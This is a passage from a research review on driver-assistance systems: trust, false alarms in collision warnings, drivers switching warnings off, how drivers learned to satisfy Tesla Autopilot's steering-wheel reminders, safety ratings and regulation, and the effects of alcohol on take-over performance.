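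A system's name affects what people expect of it. In 2019 the IIHS asked about 2,000 American drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving only their names. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Some of the difference may come from what respondents had already heard about Autopilot. The survey recorded beliefs rather than driving behaviour, but it suggests that a misleading name can give people the wrong idea of a system before they use the car. Ownership may not correct that idea. In the Chinese survey, Tesla owners knew no more about Autopilot's limits than non-owners.

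Training has a mixed record. In the Chinese survey, people trusted Autopilot less when they better understood that they had to be ready to take over, which is the effect good training should have. But in a Canadian survey of 369 drivers, those who believed they understood their systems trusted them more, and trust was unrelated to how much drivers actually knew. A short course could therefore make drivers more confident without making them better informed. Classroom teaching about the kinds of risk drivers might face also did not prevent the crashes on Volvo's test track.

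Drivers may learn more from experiencing the car's limits than from having them described. *Trust in Automated Vehicles* argues that drivers need to experience a wide range of situations, including malfunctions, to calibrate their trust well. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers who had repeatedly encountered limits reacted sooner when the car failed silently, although differences between the groups leave some doubt about the cause. A simulator could provide this experience safely, but the lessons would probably need repeating, because trust recovered quickly in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment.

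Cars can also show drivers how certain the automation is. Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, gave some drivers in a simulator a continuous display of how well the automation was performing. These drivers trusted the system less than those without the display and took control faster when they needed to, but they spent more time looking away from the road. As in Petersen and colleagues' experiment, drivers partly substituted information from the car for looking outside, though here they did so while trusting the system less.

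Nkusi and colleagues recommend that cars announce possible limits too readily rather than try to cope without telling the driver. They considered the risk that drivers would learn to wait for the announcement, but found no sign of this over five drives. Frequent announcements may have other drawbacks, since people can lose trust in warnings as well as in automation. A display is also limited to showing the uncertainty that the car's software detects. If the software mistakes a construction barrier for clear road, the display will show confidence when the driver most needs to doubt it.

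## Hazard warnings: why drivers rely on them, ignore them or switch them off

A forward collision warning sounds when the car calculates that it may hit the vehicle ahead. It is a hazard warning, which is an alert about the outside world, whereas an attention reminder is about the driver. The car cannot determine whether the driver has already seen the other vehicle, or whether that vehicle is about to turn off, so some of its warnings will be wrong or unneeded. Drivers learn from those warnings, and this affects how they respond to the next one.

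### Why a good system can give mostly false warnings

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, sorts a warning system's outcomes into four kinds. The system can warn of a real danger (a hit), fail to warn of one (a miss), warn when there is no danger (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent.

Suppose a car warns the driver when it estimates that a collision is less than two seconds away. Raising this threshold to four seconds would catch more dangers and give drivers longer to brake, but it would also trigger warnings for many drivers who were about to brake anyway. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calls this trade-off fundamental to collision warnings. Better sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

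The rarity of danger makes the trade-off much harsher. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. The chance that a given warning is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

Counting cases shows why.

| In 100,000 situations | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 100 |
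| Real warnings | 99 | 99 |
| False warnings | 999 | About 100 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 9% | 50% |

About half of the second system's warnings are false, even though it has a tenth of the false alarms. If the designer could reduce false alarms that much only by moving the threshold, the system might catch just 80% of dangers. About 44% of its warnings would then be real, but it would miss 20 dangers in every 100 instead of one. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* similarly argues that real cars collide so rarely that even a sensitive system with few false alarms will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen.

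Drivers find it much harder to learn from a system's silence than from its warnings. The first system in the table is silent in 98,902 situations, and only one of them is dangerous. But even if it were disconnected, its silence would be correct 99.9% of the time. Drivers therefore discover false alarms quickly but may drive for years without learning how many dangers the system misses.

Real false-alarm rates depend on the system and on what researchers count as false. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites an American field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning switched on. They received about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would hear about 45 false alarms.

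### Compliance and reliance

Drivers can respond to a warning system in two ways. One is compliance, which means acting when it sounds, for example by braking at the beep. The other is reliance, which in this narrower sense means relaxing while it is silent, for example by looking down at the radio because there has been no beep.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make a warning less likely to be real, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less likely to be safe. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had a voice alert that either was perfect, gave 32 false alarms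 or missed 32 of those 40 failures.

With perfect alerts, people responded to a failure in 0.41 seconds on average. With many false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. People with no alerts noticed the same failures sooner, in 0.91 seconds.

When the system missed some failures, people still responded to its alerts just as fast, in 0.37 seconds, because every alert was real. But they no longer assumed that silence meant all was well, so they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the system missed. Watching the gauge made them worse at the joystick task.

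False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. The system that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, but their tracking was worse even then. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people decide the whole system is unreliable. The groups had only eight people each and the error rates were extreme, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

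Drivers whose system rarely misses a hazard don't know in advance which kind of error to expect, as the students did. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) found in experiments that drivers were slower to recognise a hazard when the alarm failed to sound, and that excessive trust caused significant delays.

### When false alarms do harm

Researchers use the term "cry wolf" effect when people become less likely to comply with warnings after false alarms. In driving, the evidence for this effect depends largely on whether the driver can see what triggered the warning.

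A pedestrian who stays at the kerb may trigger a warning that the driver did not need. In signal detection theory, this is a false alarm, just like a warning on an empty road. But the driver can see what triggered the warning and may conclude that the system is working.

Lees and Lee compared unneeded warnings with false alarms in a simulator study of 64 drivers. A quarter of the drivers had no warnings. The rest received warnings of five real hazards, and one group received only these. A second group also received 12 unneeded warnings, for example when a parked car shifted in its space without pulling out. A third group also received 12 false alarms that seemed random.

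Only 29% of the warnings were real in the groups that received unneeded warnings or false alarms, but the two groups reacted very differently. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 with unneeded warnings, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms. When real hazards developed gradually, drivers who had received unneeded warnings braked more often than anyone else, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. The groups did not differ significantly at the final hazard, when a parked car suddenly pulled out.

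In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) tested 80 drivers in a simulated town where parked cars or other traffic hid the hazards. The warnings appeared on the windscreen, with or without a tone. In the unreliable versions, 8 of the 20 warnings were wrong or unneeded. The table shows how often drivers came within a second of a collision.

| | Windscreen only | Windscreen and tone |
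|---|---|---|
| Reliable warnings | 6% | 12% |
| With false alarms | 9% | 19% |
| With unneeded warnings | 16% | 1% |

False alarms did significant harm only when the warnings came with a tone. Each group had only ten drivers, so the differences in the windscreen-only column and the fall from 12% to 1% could be due to chance. Most importantly, a system that gave false alarms was still far better than none. Drivers with no warnings came within a second of a collision 78% of the time.

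That result probably makes unreliable warnings look better than they would in everyday driving. The drivers met 12 real hazards in about 45 minutes, so they had frequent proof that the system was useful. On a real road, months might pass between warnings that prevent a crash. The drivers also couldn't see the hazards for themselves, which gave them good reason to take every warning seriously.

The distinction between false and unneeded warnings is not settled. Naujoks and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which both kinds reduced compliance. In *Unnecessary alarms*, Kass describes warnings that were correct according to the system's algorithm but led to little or no response from drivers. Not responding to an unneeded warning may be sensible, though, and is evidence of a cry-wolf effect only if the driver then responds more slowly to a real one.

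Professionals can apparently tolerate many false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that aircraft might be getting too close to each other. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. Controllers had often acted before the alert came, because they were already watching the traffic. An attentive driver can likewise use a collision warning as a backup, but a driver who is looking at a phone depends on it.

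Even a poor warning may help distracted drivers. In Lees and Lee's experiment, half the drivers were searching for phrases on a touchscreen. Among these distracted drivers, those with any of the three warning systems, including the one with random false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than those with none.

### What Australian drivers said about their warnings

Simulator experiments last about an hour and rarely let people turn the warnings off. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios instead interviewed sixty Australian drivers by telephone, for an hour each, about how far they trusted the systems in their own cars and whether their use of them had changed. They recruited the drivers, aged 19 to 78, through Facebook, the classified advertising site Gumtree and email lists. Most had owned their current car for less than two years and drove mainly in towns. The researchers sorted the answers by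 system, grouped similar behaviours and found four responses to warnings.

Some drivers relied on warnings instead of checking for themselves. They stopped looking over their shoulder because the car had a blind-spot warning, or seldom looked at the speedometer because an alarm would sound if they went too fast. The habit could persist when they drove a car without the system. One driver said of such cars, "if I'm not seeing the signal, I'm assuming that there's nothing there". Another braked just short of a pole while reversing a son's car, which had no parking sensors.

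Other drivers ignored warnings they considered oversensitive or inconvenient. One paid no attention to the speed warning at 100 km/h, and another hit a pole while reversing because they had stopped listening to the parking alarm. The second driver also said that people who get used to the alarm can get into trouble in a car without one. A driver can evidently rely on an alarm to sound but fail to comply with it when it does.

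A third response was to turn warnings off. One driver used the lane departure warning only in the country, because bicycle lanes in the city left so little room that the warning would sound constantly. This may be reasonable because, in terms of the earlier calculation, the driver keeps the system on where a larger share of its warnings are likely to be real. Another driver turned off the speed warning simply because the beeping was annoying.

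The last group changed how they drove to avoid setting off the warnings, like the driver mentioned earlier who kept further back from the car in front. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios heard about such improvements less often than about harmful changes.

Interviews are good at showing why people do things. The driver with the bicycle lanes had a reason that a researcher would not have guessed from the car's settings. The participants seem to have been fairly candid, since some admitted to using cruise control when they were too tired to drive. But they may have misremembered what they did or made it sound better, and some described their spouse's driving instead of their own. Only one researcher coded the answers, so we don't know whether someone else would have sorted them the same way.

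The study does not report how many drivers gave each response, and sixty volunteers could not provide a reliable national figure anyway. It also cannot show how much behaviour changed, because nobody observed these drivers before they had the warnings. For example, someone who says they no longer check their blind spot may never have checked it carefully.

### How many drivers switch warnings off

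The IIHS has inspected cars being serviced at dealers to measure how many drivers leave warnings on. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports the first two surveys, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) describes the third.

| Survey | Cars | Lane system on | Front crash system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hondas, published 2016 | 184 | One-third | All but one |
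| Nine carmakers, published 2017 | 938 | 51% | 93% |
| Six carmakers, published 2024 | Nearly 2,400 | 87% | 96% |

Nearly all the Honda owners left the forward collision warning on, so they objected to the lane warning rather than to warnings in general. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* says that many people turn lane systems off because they find them annoying.

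By 2024, almost all lane systems could steer the car back as well as warn the driver, and more of them used vibration instead of sound. The two carmakers that still used visual and audible warnings had substantially lower rates of use. In about half the cars, drivers could turn the system off only through a settings menu, whereas nearly all the earlier models had a button. IIHS attributes the rise in use partly to better design and partly to growing acceptance.

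However, a driver who can't find the right menu may leave a system on without accepting it, and in many of the newer cars drivers could not turn off the front crash system at all. The surveys also recorded settings, not behaviour, so they cannot show how many of the 87% took any notice of a lane warning. Still, the settings probably reflect lasting choices. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), the journal version of the third survey, covers systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

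Speed warnings show a larger contrast. In the third survey, 71% of cars had visual speed warnings on, but only 14% had audible ones on. Some owners may have turned the sound off because it annoyed them, while others may never have turned it on. IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings already enabled, which suggests that some do not.

Turning warnings off reduces their safety benefit. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that lane departure warnings reduced relevant crashes by 11% and relevant crashes with injuries by 21%. Earlier studies had found larger benefits, and IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino estimates that the results would have matched those studies if the drivers had always kept the warnings on.

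### Keeping warnings credible

Naujoks and colleagues recommend making early warnings less urgent, because drivers tolerate silent false alarms better than audible ones. But drivers who saw only a windscreen display began braking about a tenth of a second later than those who also heard a tone, and braked harder. Drivers can easily miss a purely visual alert, according to IIHS. The Department for Transport's 2026 review recommends combining sight, sound and touch, which makes alerts harder to miss but may make drivers less tolerant of false ones.

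One compromise is to start with a visual alert and add a sound or vibration only if the driver does not respond. IIHS suggests this for speed warnings, where a few seconds' delay matters little. This approach would work less well when a collision is two seconds away.

Designers can also give drivers some leeway before a warning sounds. IIHS suggests setting audible speed alerts to begin at 5 or 10 mph over the limit, because drivers who used them tended to choose a higher threshold. The drawback is that the car does not sound an alert for moderate speeding, and this is worst on slow roads. Ten mph over the limit is 14% too fast on a 70 mph road but 50% too fast in a 20 mph zone. IIHS therefore prefers a percentage. With a 10% threshold, the alert would begin at 7 mph over the limit on the faster road and 2 mph over on the slower one.

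Another approach is to warn drivers only when they seem not to be looking. Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)*, describe a system that adjusts its warnings to the driver's head position. A driver facing the road hears fewer unneeded warnings, and one who has turned away can get an earlier alert.

But a system that gives no warning when drivers are facing the road would not help those who see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it, as some did on Volvo's test track. Drivers may also offset the extra protection by taking more risk. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2020 study in which people with an adaptive forward collision warning left themselves less time to avoid a collision.

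Lane systems that steer the car back work even if the driver ignores the warning, but drivers may leave more of the lane-keeping to the car. In the 2024 survey, 76% of cars with such a system had the steering function on. Miller and Boyle (2019) found that drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to manual driving.

*Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* describes a simulator experiment in which 43 people drove while doing another task. Distracted drivers responded to alarms from a less reliable warning system by leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, but they came to depend on more reliable systems and followed more closely.

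## Attention reminders: what drivers learn from being told to watch the road

Drivers can often look up and see whether a hazard warning was right. When they get an attention reminder, they may never find out why the system classified them as inattentive, but they soon learn what makes the reminder stop.

### How a reminder works

A driver monitoring system looks for a sign of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road. If it is missing for longer than a set time, the car displays a message. If the driver does not respond, the car adds brighter signals, sounds or vibration. Carmakers often start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving, according to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024).

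As a last resort, some cars slow to a crawl or stop, usually while still steering within the lane. Some also lock the driver out of the automation for a set period or until the next trip. The slowdown makes any collision less severe, and the lockout gives drivers who ignore alerts a reason to respond.

Mueller and colleagues recorded this sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot.

| Stage | What the driver saw and heard | Duration |
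|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, request to turn the wheel slightly | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing, one short tone | Up to about 10 seconds, but 3 on average |
| 3 | As stage 2, with two short tones | Very brief |
| 4 | Large red icon and continuous tone, while the car slowed and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip | About 9 seconds on average, including stage 3 |

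The car sometimes skipped stages, and three times it went straight from the first to the last. The timing depended on the road and on what the driver was doing. Carmakers do not disclose the exact rules.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019) compared Level 2 cars from around 2017 and found wide differences in how they monitored and warned drivers. Tesla's system had the most warning stages, Volvo's appeared to give a single warning, and Infiniti's did not seem to react to disengaged drivers. Only General Motors used a camera to watch the driver.

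### What the sensors measure in place of attention

A steering-force sensor detects small turns of the wheel. The car treats these as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel, and treats holding the wheel as a sign of attention. An attentive driver on a straight road may hold the wheel too still for the sensor to detect, while someone reading a message may have a hand on the wheel and move it enough to be counted as attentive. Some cars instead use touch sensors, which detect a still hand but provide no more information about where the driver is looking.

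A camera estimates where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. This is a closer measure of attention, because a driver cannot read a message in their lap while looking at the road. But the camera needs a clear view of the driver's eyes, and it cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the traffic from one who is daydreaming. As Mueller and colleagues point out, no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. A gaze camera would not have warned the drivers on Volvo's test track who hit an object while looking straight at it.

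### The Autopilot trial

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how 14 people responded to reminders over a month with a 2020 Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. The cars had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time and relied only on steering force.

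The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. About 98% of these ended at the first stage, after three seconds on average. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
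| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. At 60 mph, the fourth week's rate is about one reminder every three minutes. The fall in escalations is less certain than the rise in reminders because there were only 38 escalations in the first week and nine in the fourth. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

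The researchers also coded video from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week one to week four. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Once an alert ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had at first.

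The 26% rise understates how much drivers' behaviour changed. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alerts, so most were false alarms about hands being off the wheel. By the fourth week the figure was 43%. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares suggest that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with a hand on it fell from roughly 210 to 140. Drivers seem to have become better at getting the sensor to detect their hands, and also much more willing to take them off the wheel.

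The sensor may have encouraged drivers to let go of the wheel, because they still got reminders when they rested a hand on it.

Strayer and colleagues found that warnings also became more frequent as the Utah commuters gained experience with their five different cars, so the rise in reminders does not seem limited to Autopilot.

### Attention, or just the right response?

Alexandra Mueller, who led the Autopilot study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Both can be right, since drivers can change their behaviour without watching the road more closely. Mueller also called for better safeguards so that the change leads to more attentive driving.

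The fall in escalations supports Mueller's view, because long periods without a response became rarer. If the danger grows steeply the longer a driver looks away, several short lapses may be safer than one long one. But IIHS notes that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of supposed attention between them have little value.

What drivers did just before and after a first-stage reminder favours Harkey's.

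| Share of time | 10 seconds before | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands off the wheel | 48% | 35% |
| Looking at the road, windows or mirrors | 77% | 74% |
| Doing something unrelated to driving | 26% | 23% |

The reminders got more hands onto the wheel, which is roughly what the sensor measured, but did not get drivers to look at the road more. While a reminder was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road dropped to 56%, because they looked at the display instead. The researchers could not code glances for about a third of these reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses, but including the incomplete recordings made little difference to the patterns.

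Neither view explains why the drivers became more disengaged over the month. The trial had no group without reminders, and growing trust in the car could have had the same effect. The analysis also covered only the time around alerts, which at 60 mph would be at most about an eighth of the Autopilot driving in the last week. It is unknown whether drivers' attention improved or worsened during the rest.

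Researchers could separate the two readings by randomly assigning drivers different time limits and recording their glances over whole journeys. If drivers are learning to work around the reminder, those with a 30-second limit should look away for longer at a time than those with a 10-second limit. There is already a hint of this in a 2019 study, cited by Mueller and colleagues, in which people developed a sense of the timing after fairly brief use. Researchers could also stage a harmless but unexpected event on a test track, sometimes just after a reminder and sometimes long after one. If reminders restore attention, drivers should notice the event sooner when a reminder has just ended.

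Asking drivers about the road might work better than asking them to touch the wheel. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants were asked questions about driving, everyday conversational questions, or none. The driving questions improved monitoring and take-overs when participants could choose whether to do a secondary task, but had little effect when they were paid to solve difficult anagrams. These results suggest that a prompt can do more than train a reflex, but may not work when a driver badly wants to use a phone.

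The trial illustrates what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Moving the wheel may be a fair sign of attention before it is rewarded, because attentive drivers steer. It becomes a worse sign once a small movement is enough to silence an alert, because drivers can then make that movement without paying attention.

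A good sign that a driver is attentive is one that an inattentive driver would find hard to produce. Nudging the wheel takes only a moment and requires no knowledge of the traffic. Looking at the road is a better sign because it at least interrupts reading, and steering around a bend is better still because the driver has to respond to the road ahead.

### How Tesla's monitoring has changed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the US after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found Autopilot's safeguards against misuse too weak. Tesla added more alerts through a software update, but NHTSA later found that drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*.

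Tesla also moved from checking drivers' attention by steering force towards checking it by camera. Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Update Removes ‘Steering Wheel Nag’* describes an update to Full Self-Driving that dropped the request to move the wheel as long as the camera could see the driver's eyes. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that by September 2026 Tesla's cars tracked eyes, head movement and steering.

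As the sensing improved, Tesla also made the reminders more lenient. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that a 2025 version of Full Self-Driving reacted less to brief glances away, which a Tesla vice-president called "much needed". In May 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that another version "nags less too", according to EVBase's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring prompts in latest full self driving update*.

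Teslarati reports that Musk promised in 2023 to reduce the steering-wheel reminder in proportion to improvements in safety, and said in late 2025 that Tesla's system would allow phone use depending on the surrounding traffic. Fortune (2025) noted in December that the Model Y manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

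Musk's argument has some merit, because a driver who looks away is in less danger if the car makes fewer mistakes. But the driver also gets less practice at catching them, and a more lenient reminder allows longer lapses. The trial's results on steering force do not apply to cars that use a camera to monitor the driver, though drivers of those cars can presumably learn the camera's time limits in the same way. A similar trial with the newer software would show whether they do.

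### Do lockouts deter inattention?

Mueller and colleagues expected few or no lockouts, but four of the 14 drivers had at least one, and one driver had 12 of the 16. After five of the lockouts, drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds. They may not have noticed or understood the lockout message.

The researchers conclude that slowdowns and lockouts are effective deterrents, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But escalated alerts fell too, and about a quarter of them ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects drivers responding earlier in the sequence. The threat of losing Autopilot may have made them respond earlier, and the study cites survey evidence that regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more. However, the drivers may also have got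 used to the alerts, and a trial without lockouts would be needed to tell the difference.

A lockout is fair only if the sensor behind it is accurate. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the alerts began. These drivers were not simply driving hands-free, though they may still have been distracted.

Tesla has since added a longer penalty. Drivers who ignore the camera's warnings can receive a "strike", and five strikes lead to a suspension of Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek. This may deter people who would accept losing the system for one trip. A suspended driver may still use a phone, though, and will then be steering without help.

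### Letting drivers steer with the car

Cars could also give drivers more to do instead of checking whether they are paying attention. With cooperative steering, the driver can move the car within its lane, for example to leave more room for a lorry, while the automation keeps helping. In other systems, steering by hand switches the automated steering off. De Winter and colleagues' debate over shared and traded control, mentioned at the start, is partly about this choice.

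Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with one of four driver-assistance systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had cooperative steering, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise did not. Owners said what they would do after watching videos of their own make of car in three situations: on a clear road, passing a pickup and trailer that was on the lane line, and passing the same pickup after it had been weaving.

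Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the video. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

The relative percentages make the difference between the groups sound larger than it is in absolute terms. With the weaving pickup, about 10% of owners of non-cooperative systems said they would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with about 5% of owners of cooperative systems. The survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and people who bought a Ford or Nissan may differ from those who bought a Tesla or Cadillac. The comparison is fairer because each group contained one system that allowed hands-free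 driving and one that did not.

Most owners of each of the four makes believed their system kept steering when they moved within the lane, so their understanding of the design probably doesn't explain the difference. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests the simpler explanation that people avoid steering if they have to reactivate the system each time.

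The mistaken belief also weakens the argument that the non-cooperative design prevents mode confusion. Supporters reason that if the system switches off completely, either the driver or the car is steering. But a Tesla owner who nudges the car sideways and expects it to resume steering is still confused about the mode.

Experiments on steering offer some support for sharing control. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* cites a 2012 simulator study by Mulder, Abbink and Boer in which drivers felt the system's suggested steering through the wheel and had to add their own force. They drove more safely and steered more smoothly. However, most systems on sale allow the driver to steer but don't require it, and on a long straight motorway there is little for the driver to add. Many owners would also resist having to share the steering, since about two-thirds or more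 of each group in the survey preferred to let the system steer on its own.

### Ratings and rules in late 2026

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial driving automation in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must, among other things, monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible alerts, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that none of the first 14 systems earned a good rating. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives the ratings for each part.

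| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The systems did better on alerts than on detecting whether an alert was needed. These ratings cover cars from 2021 to 2024, and Tesla's ratings are for 2023 software, so they do not describe the latest versions. A fair score also does not guarantee that a system monitors drivers adequately. The two Ford systems had the best monitoring scores, but after two fatal crashes investigators asked Ford to improve how BlueCruise detects distraction.

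Euro NCAP, which rates car safety for European buyers, introduced grades for assisted driving in 2020 that weigh the help a car gives against how well it keeps the driver involved. Mueller and colleagues' survey paper cites Euro NCAP among those who think reliable automation makes a car's behaviour more predictable and helps drivers intervene appropriately. Others fear that reliability makes drivers complacent. Both views could be true of different drivers, or of the same driver at different times.

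IIHS and Euro NCAP can only influence what people buy, but European law now requires driver monitoring. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Union began to require a camera that watches the driver's face throughout the journey. Assisted-driving systems also need approval. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. Five more EU countries accepted its decision. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system. The regulator's assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers cannot check how well the monitoring performed.

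The United States relies more on recalls and investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates crashes but can only recommend changes, criticised the lack of federal guidelines for Level 2 systems and asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring on new cars. In September, congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when the camera has a poor view of the driver, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

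The NTSB wants monitoring to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same direction. It also wants alerts timed to minimise how long drivers look away from the road, and warnings when short glances away add up over a long period. Those warnings would detect the habit that grew during the Autopilot trial, where drivers avoided escalating alerts by keeping each lapse brief.

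## Impairment: driving drunk, tired or unfit because the car will help

Impairment means reduced fitness to drive because of alcohol, drugs, sleepiness, illness or poor sight. A drunk driver can satisfy many attention reminders by resting a hand on the wheel and staring straight ahead. An impaired driver may follow all the car's instructions and still be too slow or confused to correct its mistakes.

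People often confuse three claims about impairment and automation that need separate evidence: that impaired people supervise automation badly, that automation makes people more willing to drive impaired, and that it protects people who would have driven impaired anyway. All three could be true at once. Automation might make each drunk journey safer but lead more people to drive home from the pub, and those drivers might still miss its mistakes.

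| Claim | What would test it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people supervise automation badly | Comparing the same people drunk and sober, or sleepy and alert | A few small experiments, mostly on Level 3 |
| Automation leads to more impaired driving | Counting impaired trips with and without access to automation | Surveys of intentions and some interviews |
| Automation protects people who would have driven anyway | Comparing crashes on similar impaired trips with automation on and off | Mainly inference from how the systems work |

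### How alcohol affects take-overs and glances

In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested 36 people in a simulator with a placebo and at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05% and 0.08%. The legal limit in most American states is 0.08%. The simulated car drove itself at Level 3 and prompted people to take over in seven situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The prompt was a spoken "take over" and a picture of hands grasping a steering wheel.

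At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, drivers took significantly longer to take over, and controlled their speed and steering less well afterwards. At 0.05% they did worse on fewer measures, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study had only 36 participants, so this does not show that 0.05% is harmless. The drivers also had only a simple secondary task to put down, and Wiedemann and colleagues call for tests with more complex ones.

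The experiment provides little evidence about heavy drinkers. MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, a trial registration that appears to be for this study, limited participation to people who had between one drink a month and 14 a week and who scored low on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Heavy drinkers may cope better with a given dose, but they may also drive after drinking far more than these participants did.

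There is very little other research. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, covered 53 experiments, of which only Wiedemann and colleagues' study was about automated cars. The review counted a second experiment as involving automation, but the participants drove manually, and "automated" referred to skills such as lane-keeping that experienced drivers perform without much thought.

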